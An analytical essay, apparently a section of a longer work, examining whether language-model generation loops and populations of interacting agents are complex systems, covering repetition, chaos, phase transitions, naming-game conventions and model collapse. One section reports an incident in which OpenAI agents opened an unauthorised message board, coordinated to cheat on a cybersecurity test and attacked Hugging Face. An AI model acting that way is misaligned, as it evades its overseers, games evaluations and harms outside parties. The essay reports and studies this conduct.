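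When a model writes text from its own earlier output, the loop provides feedback that a single forward pass lacks, and sampling adds randomness. The process is also open, since it needs electricity and usually starts from a user's prompt. The weights stay fixed, and so do existing tokens, because the loop only adds new ones to the end.

Whether the loop satisfies Wiesner and Ladyman's disorder condition depends on how strictly one reads the condition, as with a training run. The loop has some randomness, but one network calculates the probabilities for every token. It is a bit like a single ant following its own trail, which has feedback but not the interactions among many ants found in a colony. The loop would be a better candidate for a complex system if it produced order that a single forward pass couldn't.

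### Getting stuck in a repetition

The simplest such order is repetition. Models such as GPT-2 often write the same phrase over and over under greedy decoding, in which the software always picks the most probable token. Sampling approaches greedy decoding as the temperature falls to zero.

Farid compares a repetition loop to a ball in a well that random shaking can knock out. The depth of the well corresponds to Δ, the gap between the score of the token that continues the loop and the score of its best competitor. If there are only two possible tokens, the probability of leaving at any one step is 1/(1 + e^(Δ/T)). For a gap of 5, this gives:

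| Temperature | Probability of leaving at each step | Average number of tokens before leaving |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.005% | About 22,000 |
| 1 | 0.7% | About 150 |
| 2 | 7.6% | About 13 |

Farid tested this relationship on twelve repetition loops in GPT-2. At low temperatures, the logarithm of the escape probability fell linearly as 1/T increased. The slope was 1.05 to 1.12 times the measured gap, close to the predicted ratio of 1.

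The gap also grows as the phrase repeats, until it levels off. Induction heads probably contribute, since they continue earlier patterns. But no loop is permanent at a fixed temperature above zero. A model that writes N tokens has about N chances to leave the loop, so it will probably escape if N × e^(−Δ/T) is around 1 or more, where Δ is the gap and T is the temperature. The temperature needed is therefore about Δ/ln N. For a gap of 5, the model needs a temperature of about 1.1 to escape within 100 tokens, but only 0.54 within 10,000.

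Farid also tried to break the loops by raising the temperature when one began, deleting the text back to where the loop started, and continually adjusting the temperature. Each method removed exact repetitions, but none produced more coherent text than the best fixed temperature. He attributes this to the repeated phrase, which remains in the text while the methods mainly change the sampler. Low temperatures caused a similar problem on school mathematics in Qwen3-0.6B, a small reasoning model, which kept reworking the same step until it reached its token limit.

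These experiments used small models, and larger ones may need different temperatures. The results are good evidence that earlier output can trap later output, but weaker evidence of complexity, because a microphone too close to its loudspeaker also produces a pattern that nobody designed, with very few parts.

### Paraphrases that come back

In a different kind of loop, the model replaces the whole text each round. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, asked open and commercial models to paraphrase a human-written text, then to paraphrase the result, and so on for 15 rounds. A paragraph can be reworded in a vast number of ways, but the models soon began repeating a few versions, often alternating between two.

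With greedy decoding and a limit on length, the texts must eventually repeat, because there are only finitely many of them and the same input always leads to the same output. But a cycle could be too long to observe in practice, so this doesn't explain why the cycles were so short, or why they appeared across different models, text lengths and prompts. Changing the sampling settings, or alternating between prompts or between models, disrupted them only slightly.

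This cycle is order that survives disturbance, one of Wiesner and Ladyman's products of complexity, but it may have a simple cause. If two wordings of a sentence are much more probable than any other, and the instruction makes the model less likely to repeat the one it has just read, the model will alternate between them. Counting the sentences that alternate independently would help show whether the cycle belongs to the text as a whole or consists of many separate cycles in individual sentences.

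Anthropic described a slower kind of drift in its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4. When copies of the model talked to each other, their conversations tended to move towards consciousness and spiritual themes. Both copies had the same weights, so any slight preference for a subject could grow as each responded to the other. The drift is therefore better evidence of one model's feedback on itself than of interaction between different agents.

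### Temperature as a control variable

Unlike a model's scale, temperature is a single number that an engineer can change while keeping the weights and the prompt the same. That makes it much closer to what physicists mean by a control variable.

At low temperatures, models tend to write repetitive text, and at high temperatures they write nonsense. In *Phase transition in large language models and the criticality of natural languages*, Nakaishi, Nishikawa and Hukushima (2024) argue that a phase transition separates the two. They measured correlations in generated text, meaning how much a token helps predict later ones, and found that these changed qualitatively at a temperature of about 1. They conclude that natural language lies near a critical point.

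The change may occur near T = 1 because the sampler there uses the network's probabilities unaltered, and training has adjusted those probabilities to match human text. If human text has long-range correlations, a good imitation should have them too, and raising or lowering the temperature makes the imitation worse. The correlations at T = 1 could then come from the training text rather than from the loop. *Power-Law Correlations Without Apparent Temperature-Tuned Criticality in Fixed-Tree Hierarchical Languages* (2026) describes artificial languages that may be a counterexample, since they have power-law correlations but no apparent critical temperature.

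Arnold, Holtorf and colleagues (2024), in *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models*, looked instead for temperatures at which the distribution of outputs changes fastest. They generated 20,480 outputs of ten tokens at each temperature and found peaks near 0.02 and 0.5. But they think the second may be a crossover, a gradual change without a transition. They found a similar peak in a basic model that picks each word by how common it is, ignoring all the other words. Since such a peak can appear without any interaction between words, it isn't evidence of collective behaviour.

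Ten tokens are also very few. In physics, a transition becomes perfectly sharp only in the limit of infinitely many interacting parts, so researchers check how it changes as the system grows. The comparison with physics is also inexact because a language model applies the temperature T to one token at a time. In a physical system at temperature T, the probability of each complete arrangement depends on its total energy, and Arnold and colleagues acknowledge that the model's texts don't follow this rule.

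In *Phase Transitions in Large Language Models and the O(N) Model*, Sun and Haghighat (2025) treat each token as a spin, like an atom in a magnet, and attention as the interaction between spins. They report that a quantity they call the energy of the text follows a scaling law near a critical temperature. Above that temperature, the energy is much higher for large models than for small ones, and they infer that large models are aware of writing nonsense. The difference in energy doesn't justify that conclusion, but the scaling law is closer to what a physicist would look for than a jump in a benchmark score.

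There is therefore better evidence that the text changes around T = 1 than that this change is a phase transition. Even a true transition would not show that the loop had brought itself to a critical point, because whoever runs the model sets the temperature.

### Chaos, rounding and chance

Small changes in a prompt can produce completely different answers, which some researchers take as evidence of chaos. In a chaotic system, a small difference δ grows on average as δ(t) ≈ δ(0)e^(λt), where the Lyapunov exponent λ is positive. With λ = 0.3 per step, a difference of 10⁻¹⁰ reaches 10⁻² after about 61 steps. Chaos concerns deterministic systems, so two answers that differ because the sampler made different random choices are not evidence of it.

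Rounding is harder to exclude. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can slightly change the sum. Graphics processors may change that order depending on which other requests they are handling, so the results can differ slightly even when the text and settings are identical. Chaos would amplify these differences, but even without chaos they can change which token is chosen when two tokens have almost the same score.

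Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, used greedy decoding to remove chance from token selection in a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model. They added tiny random changes to the vectors that represent the prompt and compared the resulting answers. In about 90% of pairs, the two answers began with identical tokens, and the distance between the model's internal vectors in the two runs could even shrink. Then one token differed and the texts quickly separated. The distance grew too abruptly to estimate a Lyapunov exponent reliably.

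Jaca and colleagues still consider this a hallmark of chaos, along with several patterns in the internal vectors. Another of their experiments, which limited attention to a window of recent tokens, suggests a simpler explanation. With some medium-sized windows, the texts never separated, because identical new tokens pushed the altered prompt out of the window before any token had changed. Choosing a token erases small variations, much as a logic gate pushes a voltage back to 0 or 1. A large window still contains the altered prompt, which keeps affecting every later prediction until it changes a close choice between tokens.

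The alterations were also very small, from 0.00025 to 0.0005 in total length. In the 16-bit format the model used, neighbouring numbers between 0.5 and 1 are about 0.0005 apart, so the effect of the alterations is hard to separate from that of rounding. The experiment shows that generation is sensitive to small changes, but it doesn't show that generation is chaotic.

Jones (2026), in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, found much better evidence of chaos in an unusual kind of loop. The loop feeds back the average of all the tokens' vectors, weighted by their probabilities, instead of choosing one token. If the model gives "cat" a probability of 0.6 and "dog" 0.4, the next input is a blend of the two. Small differences can therefore survive from one step to the next. The prompt stays fixed and the model receives only the latest blend, so the state doesn't grow.

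The loop either settled into repeating text or became chaotic, depending on the temperature and on a fixed vector that Jones sometimes added inside the network. Without the added vector, chaos appeared in 11 of the 14 models in one survey. In four longer tests, the chaotic temperatures lay between about 0.6 and 1.9. A small change in the scores barely moves the average at very high temperatures, because the probability is spread so evenly, or at very low ones, because a single token usually has almost all of it.

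To separate chaos from rounding, Jones ran each loop twice and changed only how the processor grouped the calculations. He used 64-bit numbers, which keep rounding errors tiny. In the smallest model, the two runs drifted more than 1% apart for 190 of 192 chaotic loops, at about the time predicted by the loops' Lyapunov exponents. For 182 of 192 repeating loops, the runs stayed within 1% of each other for all 1,500 steps. When he kept the grouping the same, the two runs matched exactly. Rounding therefore caused the initial difference, and whether it grew depended on the loop. In a lower-precision format, rounding errors were so large that the runs separated within a step or two for both kinds of loop.

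Jones stresses that ordinary sampled generation is a different system, and his tests of ordinary text showed less dramatic effects. When Qwen2.5-7B solved 256 school mathematics problems with greedy decoding, changing the grouping altered 2.3% of its answers. In three reasoning models that sampled tokens, it altered 10–22% of answers, although each step used the same random draws in both runs. All of these changes were on problems where at least one run had reached its length limit, and none of the 477 answers changed where both runs finished. A longer limit didn't resolve this in the one model he retested, so the rate for completed reasoning is still uncertain.

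Chaos can occur when a trained network takes its own continuous output as input, but nobody has clearly shown it in ordinary text generation. Even if someone did, chaos alone wouldn't make the loop a complex system.

### Are language models non-ergodic?

In *A non-ergodic framework for understanding emergent capabilities in Large Language Models*, Marín (2025) says he has proved that language models are non-ergodic. He also argues that they operate as complex adaptive systems, like those Holland studied.

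A process is ergodic if averaging over one long run gives the same result as averaging over many runs at a single time. Repeated tosses of a fair coin are ergodic, because both averages give 50% heads. Suppose a prompt makes a model equally likely to answer in English or French, and the model keeps to the language it starts with. This process is not ergodic, because any one long answer is either 0% or 100% French, while the average over many answers is 50%.

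Marín's argument for non-ergodicity relies mainly on path dependence. Early words in a story restrict what can happen later, and two contexts that need the same amount of computation can lead to different next words. But those contexts are different states of the loop, and nearly any useful program responds differently to different inputs. A calculator does about the same amount of computation for 2 + 3 as for 2 + 4, and the different answers don't make it non-ergodic.

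Every growing text is non-ergodic in the sense that it never returns to an earlier state, as is a file that records coin tosses. A more interesting test would take a summary of the text, such as how often it uses a word or language, and compare its average over time within one run with its average across runs. Marín never makes this comparison.

He instead adapts an equation from the biologist Stuart Kauffman's theory of the adjacent possible, which concerns how existing things combine to make new ones possible:

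Mₜ₊₁ = Mₜ + Σ αᵢ C(Mₜ, i)

Here Mₜ is the number of things that exist at time t, C(Mₜ, i) is the number of ways to choose i of them, and αᵢ limits how many of those combinations succeed. Marín adds limits for a model's design, training and context. He doesn't count the possibilities or track their growth in any of his experiments.

The experiments tested GPT-2 XL, OPT-1.3B and Pythia-1.4B on multiple-choice mathematics questions. The first experiment looked for phase transitions as the questions became harder, but Marín had labelled the questions easy, medium or hard according to their order in the dataset. The best scores he reports for GPT-2 XL and OPT were 20% and 8.9%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Changes in such low scores are poor evidence that an ability has appeared.

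His second experiment tested whether limits of design, training and context determine performance. These limits explained at least 95% of the variation in performance, but "performance" was itself a weighted combination of the three measurements, so a close match was almost guaranteed. The measure of design limits also changed with the difficulty of the questions, although the models' designs did not.

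In the third experiment, Marín shuffled the answer options in 30 questions and found that the models' solutions varied in length and number of steps. He sampled these solutions at random, so some variation would occur even without shuffling, and his results don't show how much. They also don't show path dependence in any special sense, because a question with its options in a different order is a different input.

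Non-ergodicity wouldn't make language models complex, since a simple program that tosses a coin once and prints the result forever is also non-ergodic. Language models may well be non-ergodic in interesting ways, though, and the English-or-French example suggests how to test this.

### Learning from the prompt

Marín has a better argument for adaptivity, which is that models adjust their weights in training and then respond to the context of each conversation. These changes happen in two different systems, the training run and the writing loop, so the loop is adaptive only if responding to context counts as adaptation by itself.

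The best candidate is in-context learning, in which a model learns a task from examples in its input. A capable model will probably continue "1 → 3, 2 → 6, 4 →" with 12 and "1 → 2, 2 → 4, 4 →" with 8. The model's weights don't change in either case.

Work by von Oswald and colleagues, which Farid discusses, shows that attention can do this in a way that closely resembles training. Suppose that the rule is y = wx, where w is unknown and starts at zero. One step of gradient descent on the squared errors, with step size η, gives w = η Σ xᵢyᵢ. The prediction for a new input x is then

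η Σ yᵢ(xᵢx).

An attention layer without softmax can calculate this sum directly. The new input x is the query, each earlier input xᵢ is a key, and each answer yᵢ is a value. In the first example, with a step size of 0.2, w is 0.2 × (1×3 + 2×6) = 3, and the prediction for 4 is 12. In the second, w is 2 and the prediction is 8. The layer's weights stay the same, but the rule it applies depends on the examples. This layer is simplified, and full-size models may learn from examples in other ways.

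The writing loop can adapt even though the network is a fixed function that has only received a longer input. Similarly, a simulated ant can follow fixed rules throughout its life while the colony adapts to a new food source, because the pheromone trail stores what the ants have found. In the writing loop, the text stores what the model has found. If a model tries a method, writes down that it failed and then tries a better one, its earlier output has improved its later behaviour.

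A response to earlier text must bring improvement to count as adaptation, because a repetition loop also responds to earlier text and nobody would call it adaptive. Olsson and colleagues measured such an improvement. They found that models predict the 500th token of a text better than the 50th. By Wiesner and Ladyman's definition, then, the loop in which a model writes from its own earlier output can be adaptive.

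This adaptivity is modest, though. The branch predictor in NVIDIA's Vera processor also combines fixed rules with a changing record and performs better as a result. In-context learning is much more flexible, and it arose in training without anyone designing it. But it doesn't meet Holland's stricter definition, which requires the components themselves to adapt or learn. It also usually ends with the conversation, because a new conversation starts without the old text.

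Some chatbots keep notes from earlier conversations and add them to later prompts. The adaptation then lasts longer but works the same way, since the notes are more text for the same fixed network. Updating the weights during use would be a bigger change, because the system's components would then change in response to the text it had processed and generated, and the network would respond differently even to the same prompt.

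Developers can already create a slower feedback loop, from a model's output to its weights, by training the model on text that it or an earlier model generated. This counts as adaptation only if the new weights work better. If the training text contains the model's mistakes and nothing corrects them, the next version may learn to repeat them.

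## Populations of interacting language models

The widest boundary includes many models that exchange messages, and sometimes people too. The parts are now agents, each made up of a language model, the software that runs it, and a record of its past inputs.

A population of interacting language models can meet conditions for being a complex system that a single model does not easily meet, because its agents act partly at random and can affect one another without central control. But the agents are often copies of one model, so when they all end up doing the same thing, it may be because they influenced one another or because they were alike from the start.

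### Agreeing on a name

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, studied populations of language models using the naming game, a standard model of how conventions form. A program repeatedly picks two agents at random from a population of 24 and asks each to choose one of ten letters. Both agents gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent's prompt lists its last five interactions, including its partners' choices. The prompt describes a game between two players and never mentions a population, so nothing rewards agreement across the group.

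The populations nevertheless converged on a single letter. Those made of Llama 3, Llama 3.1 or Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents converged within 15 rounds, and those made of Llama 2 agents took longer. Populations of 200 Llama 3 agents also converged. Several letters were about equally common at first, and then one quickly took over. Each successful match makes two agents more likely to use that letter with their next partners, much as each ant that follows a trail strengthens it for others.

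Some letters won more often than others. To find out why, Flint Ashery and colleagues reduced the list to Q and M. Agents with no memory chose the two letters almost equally often, but most populations settled on M. The researchers then started populations with complete agreement on one letter and added committed agents, which always chose the other.

| Model | First choices that were M | Populations that settled on M | Committed agents needed to overturn Q | Committed agents needed to overturn M |
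|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 49% | 40 of 40 | 1 of 48 | 6 of 48 |
| Llama 3.1 | 51% | 40 of 40 | 0 of 24 | 10 of 24 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50% | 26 of 40 | 5 of 24 | 5 of 24 |
| Llama 2 | 50% | 36 of 40 | 11 of 24 | 16 of 24 |

The share of committed agents needed to overturn a convention ranged from zero to 67%. Llama 3.1 populations abandoned Q without any committed agents. A similar experiment with people found a threshold of about 25%. The Llama 3 populations were larger and had shorter memories in this test, so their thresholds aren't strictly comparable with the others. Below the threshold, most agents kept using the old letter, so the convention has some of the robustness that Wiesner and Ladyman list among the products of complexity.

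The collective bias is strong in three of the models. It is doubtful for Claude, because 40 tosses of a fair coin would split at least as unevenly as 26 to 14 about 8% of the time.

Flint Ashery and colleagues traced the bias in Llama 3.1 to the third interaction. After a success, an agent nearly always repeated its letter, and after a failure it nearly always switched. But an agent that had failed twice, first playing M against Q and then Q against M, chose M next 85% of the time. An agent with the letters reversed, playing Q against M and then M against Q, chose Q only 45% of the time. The two rates would be equal if the agents were unbiased.

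The bias is absent from single agents' first choices, but anyone could detect it in one agent by writing the right two-round history into its prompt, so it is slightly misleading to say that single agents lack the bias. The population produces such histories and amplifies the small preference they reveal.

### Interaction or shared training

Barrie and Törnberg objected in 2025 that the models might have learned the naming game from their training text. That text may have included the advice to repeat a successful choice and the finding that such coordination games end in agreement. If the models recognised the game and drew on this material, the experiment would reproduce a known result instead of generating a new one.

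Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, answered that repeating the first successful letter would prevent a population from agreeing, since different pairs succeed with different letters. When they asked the models whether they were playing with one player or a population, the models always answered one player. They also argued that agents following a memorised script would not give up an established convention when a minority pressed them to.

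The reply is a good answer to the idea that the models had memorised the outcome, but a weaker one to the idea that they shared preferences from training. When the list contained the whole alphabet, Llama 3 agents preferred A from the start and their populations settled on A, which takes little negotiation when every agent already favours it.

*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) tested this on twelve smaller open models. Conventions formed in at least 90% of runs for ten models and never for the other two. In these runs, every agent saw the ten names in the same order, so they could easily agree without learning from one another. Bin Tareaf then gave each agent its own shuffled list. Seven of the eight models he retested still reached agreement every time, but took 1.5 to 2.6 times as long. The eighth failed to reach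 agreement in one of three runs and was far slower in the others.

Flint Ashery and colleagues had shuffled the list for every agent at every interaction, so this flaw doesn't affect their results. Even with shuffled lists, Bin Tareaf's populations agreed 2 to 28 times as fast as a classical simulation of the game, which he attributes to a shared preference for certain names. Agreement could also depend on trivial details. When he described each agent's persona in a table instead of a sentence, one model went from forming conventions in 90% of runs to never forming them.

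Differences between runs are better evidence of interaction than speed is. A shared preference might explain why all 40 Llama 3.1 populations chose M, but not why 26 Claude populations agreed on M and 14 on Q, since the agents in all 40 Claude populations had the same weights and instructions. Without interaction, each population would have stayed divided. One letter must have gained an early lead by chance in each run, and the agents' effects on one another then spread it to everyone.

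Researchers who want to rule out shared preferences need to check more than the agents' first choices. *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, a 2026 study of 16 agents in fixed networks with three neighbours each, tested for bias with 2,000 prompts that contained no memory. That test would reveal an initial preference for one option, but not a bias that appears only after two failures.

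### Whether a group is more than its members

Agreement is a simple kind of order, because every agent does the same thing. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) looked for coordination in which agents do different things that fit together. Ten GPT-4.1 agents each guessed a whole number from 0 to 50, and their guesses had to add up to a hidden target. They didn't see one another's guesses or know the size of the group. After each round, they learned only whether the total was too high or too low.

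Identical agents usually fail to make their guesses add up to a target number. Suppose the target is 137. If all ten agents guess 13, the total is 130, and if they all guess 14, it is 140. To reach 137 with whole numbers, some agents have to guess higher than others.

Riedl ran 200 groups of agents in each of three conditions. In the first, the agents received only the rules and advice on how to search. In the second, each agent also received a persona, such as an engineer who likes classical music. In the third, the agents had personas and were also told to think about what the other agents might guess.

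One of his measures is

S = I(V; V′) − Σ I(Xₖ; V′),

where V is the group's error in one round, V′ is its error in the next, and Xₖ is the difference between agent k's guess and an equal share of the target. A positive score means that the group's error predicts its next error better than the agents' separate contributions do when their information is added up.

A positive score doesn't by itself prove that the agents interact. Suppose two agents each guess 0 or 1 at random and rarely change their guesses, independently of each other. This round's total gives about 1.5 bits of information about the next total, while each agent's guess alone gives about 0.5 bits. The score is about 0.5, although neither agent affects the other. Riedl therefore compared the groups with shuffled versions of their data and with simulated agents that responded to the feedback independently.

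Only about 3.5% of the groups passed the shuffling test individually, below the 5% expected by chance. But across all the groups, the corrected scores tended to be above zero in every condition. A second test measured synergy between pairs of agents, as in the studies of attention heads. The strictest version sorted guesses into three levels and used the simulated agents as a baseline, and in that version only the groups told to think about others showed synergy.

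Those groups also behaved more predictably. The combined guesses of three agents helped predict the group's next error, whereas in the other two conditions they barely helped. But their guesses predicted it no better than those of the best pair among the three. Riedl compares this to a mean field in physics, where each particle responds to the average of all the others instead of to particular neighbours.

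Success rates were about the same in all three conditions, so the coordination didn't make the groups more successful overall. Synergy on its own didn't predict success either, but groups did better when they had both synergy and redundancy, which Riedl interprets as different roles combined with a shared goal. His results are reasonable evidence that a prompt can change how agents coordinate in this one game, but he didn't try to show that a group outperforms a single agent.

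The instruction to think about others is also a form of design. It told agents to complement the group but didn't specify which of them should guess high. Similarly, Jacobson's rule didn't fix each transfer's share of a link.

Riedl and Rosas argue that agents must differ in some way to produce synergy, because identical or fully synchronised parts carry only redundant information. By that standard, a naming-game population shows no emergence once every agent uses the same letter, even though the agents' interactions produced that order. Synergy is a better test for a division of labour than for a convention, so its absence doesn't rule out self-organisation.

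### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, a large group of agents organised itself outside any experiment on cooperation. OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents to work separately on a difficult cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). About 1,200 of them began communicating through a message board that OpenAI had not authorised and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

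The main independent account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, spent a total of six days at OpenAI. In a summary of the findings, Greenblatt (2026) writes that the agents used the board to help one another cheat on the test, and that the attack was an offshoot of this.

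If the agents had stayed isolated, they would have resembled Weaver's disorganised complexity, and averages would have described them well. The board introduced feedback, because one agent's message could change what many others did later. It worked somewhat like a pheromone trail, though its messages could carry far more information.

The resulting organisation was more centralised than an ant colony. Axios describes a hierarchy in which the agent that created the board passed its work to a successor with a larger computing budget, which then assigned jobs to others. If the disorder condition excludes any central coordination, the later stages of the incident fit it poorly. But nobody at OpenAI had appointed the coordinator, so the hierarchy is evidence of self-organisation.

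This single uncontrolled case shows that agents can form a group that is more than a collection of individuals, even when their designers meant to keep them apart. It can't show how often such groups form, because the case was investigated for the harm it had caused. It also can't show which features of the models or the test made this group form, because there was no comparison group without a board. The 700 agents are not independent observations, since they could read the same messages.

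The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that outside researchers would need to run the models themselves and try to reproduce the behaviour to find its causes. METR also suggests removing parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour changes. These experiments could help separate the effects of the messages from tendencies the agents already shared.

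### Learning from one another's text

Models can also influence one another without exchanging messages, when developers train one model on text that another wrote. People publish model-written text, and other developers may collect it for their own models months or years later.

In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (*Nature*, 2024), Shumailov and colleagues trained a series of models, each on text from the one before, and found that the models got worse. Rare material disappears first. For example, if a word makes up one in 1,000 words of the original text, a 1,000-word sample written by a model trained on that text has about a 37% chance of not containing it. If the word is missing and the next model learns word frequencies only from that sample, neither that model nor its successors will ever use the word.

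Their main experiments replaced most or all of the original text at each generation. When they kept a random 10% of it, the damage was much smaller. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, also from 2024, Gerstgrasser and colleagues instead added each generation's output to all the earlier data. In a simple statistical model, replacing the data makes the error grow in proportion to the number of generations n. If the data accumulates, the error grows only as

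1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²,

which never exceeds about 1.64 times its first value. Their experiments with small language models also avoided collapse when the data accumulated.

Model collapse therefore depends on how models are trained and isn't inevitable. It also doesn't require a population, because one model retrained repeatedly on its own output can collapse. The feedback loop between models and their training data is a better candidate for a complex system when many developers train on a shared web and people choose which text to publish, correct or discard. But the experiments on collapse left out most of those interactions.

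### Complex populations with simple members

A naming-game population meets Wiesner and Ladyman's conditions fairly easily while its convention is forming. It has many agents that interact repeatedly, disorder from random pairing and sampling, and feedback from the agents' memories. It also needs a supply of electricity and computation. It shows several products of complexity, including self-organisation and memory. The software that pairs the agents is a kind of central control, but it doesn't influence which letter they choose.

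The individual agents need not be complex. With two letters and a memory of five interactions, an agent can have only 1,365 histories, including the shorter ones at the start, so a table with one probability for each history is enough to play the game. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, a 2026 study, replaces the models with choice rules extracted from four of them, because running live models in large populations would cost too much. It reports that populations using these rules behave very much like populations of the original models.

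A population of lookup tables can form a convention, even though a single lookup table has no feedback or self-organisation. The complexity comes from the repeated interactions, as it does in Bénard cells, whose individual molecules are not complex systems. Complex parts also need not produce complex collective behaviour. Every passenger in a lift is a complex organism, but their total weight is a simple sum.

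Some collective behaviour still requires capable members. Riedl found that groups of a small Llama model largely failed at the guessing game, while groups of larger models did about as well as GPT-4.1. A small table could not have written the messages in the Hugging Face incident. This evidence does not show whether each member meets the conditions for complexity.

### Whether safety advice needs the label

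In their 2022 series *Pragmatic AI Safety*, Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside treat both AI technology and the field of AI research as complex systems. They argue that the problems of AI are too interconnected to solve separately and too organised to treat statistically, which places them in Weaver's middle category. From this they conclude that technical work isn't enough to prevent catastrophes, and that incentives, safety culture and protocols also need to improve.

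This advice applies whether or not a language model is complex. Airlines need a good safety culture because the people who build, fly and maintain aircraft depend on one another, even though Amaral and Ottino class an aircraft as complicated rather than complex. A laboratory would need one too, even if its engineers understood every weight in its models.

*Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics and Society* (Hendrycks, 2024) adds that interventions in complex systems often have unintended side effects. This warning depends on how the parts interact. In the naming game, for example, Llama 3 populations gave up one letter much more readily than the other. Calling the population complex gives a reason to expect such differences, but not a way to predict their size.

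Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen argue in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) that AI systems and their surroundings have many features of complex systems, including feedback from training on model-written text. Because this makes the effects of AI deeply uncertain, they propose principles for when regulators should intervene, how institutions should adapt, and what level of risk should trigger action.

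They use Simon's definition, under which a system is complex if it has many parts whose interactions make inferring the behaviour of the whole "not a trivial matter". The 6502 microprocessor arguably meets this definition, since Jonas and Kording could not work out how it functioned from complete records of its transistors. If the definition includes a microprocessor, it can't by itself justify special rules for AI.

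The uncertainty itself is a better reason to follow their advice, but its source affects which remedy will work. If regulators can't predict a system because a company keeps its design secret, disclosure may be enough. If the system's behaviour depends on interactions that nobody has yet observed, as in the Internet's collapse of 1986, even complete disclosure of the parts may not be enough. In that case, regulators would also need to monitor the system in use and be able to change the rules quickly.

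The naming game results directly support Flint Ashery and colleagues' conclusion that developers should test models in groups as well as individually. Tests of single agents' first choices did not reveal the bias that appeared in populations of those agents. This reason for testing groups holds whether or not the groups count as complex systems.
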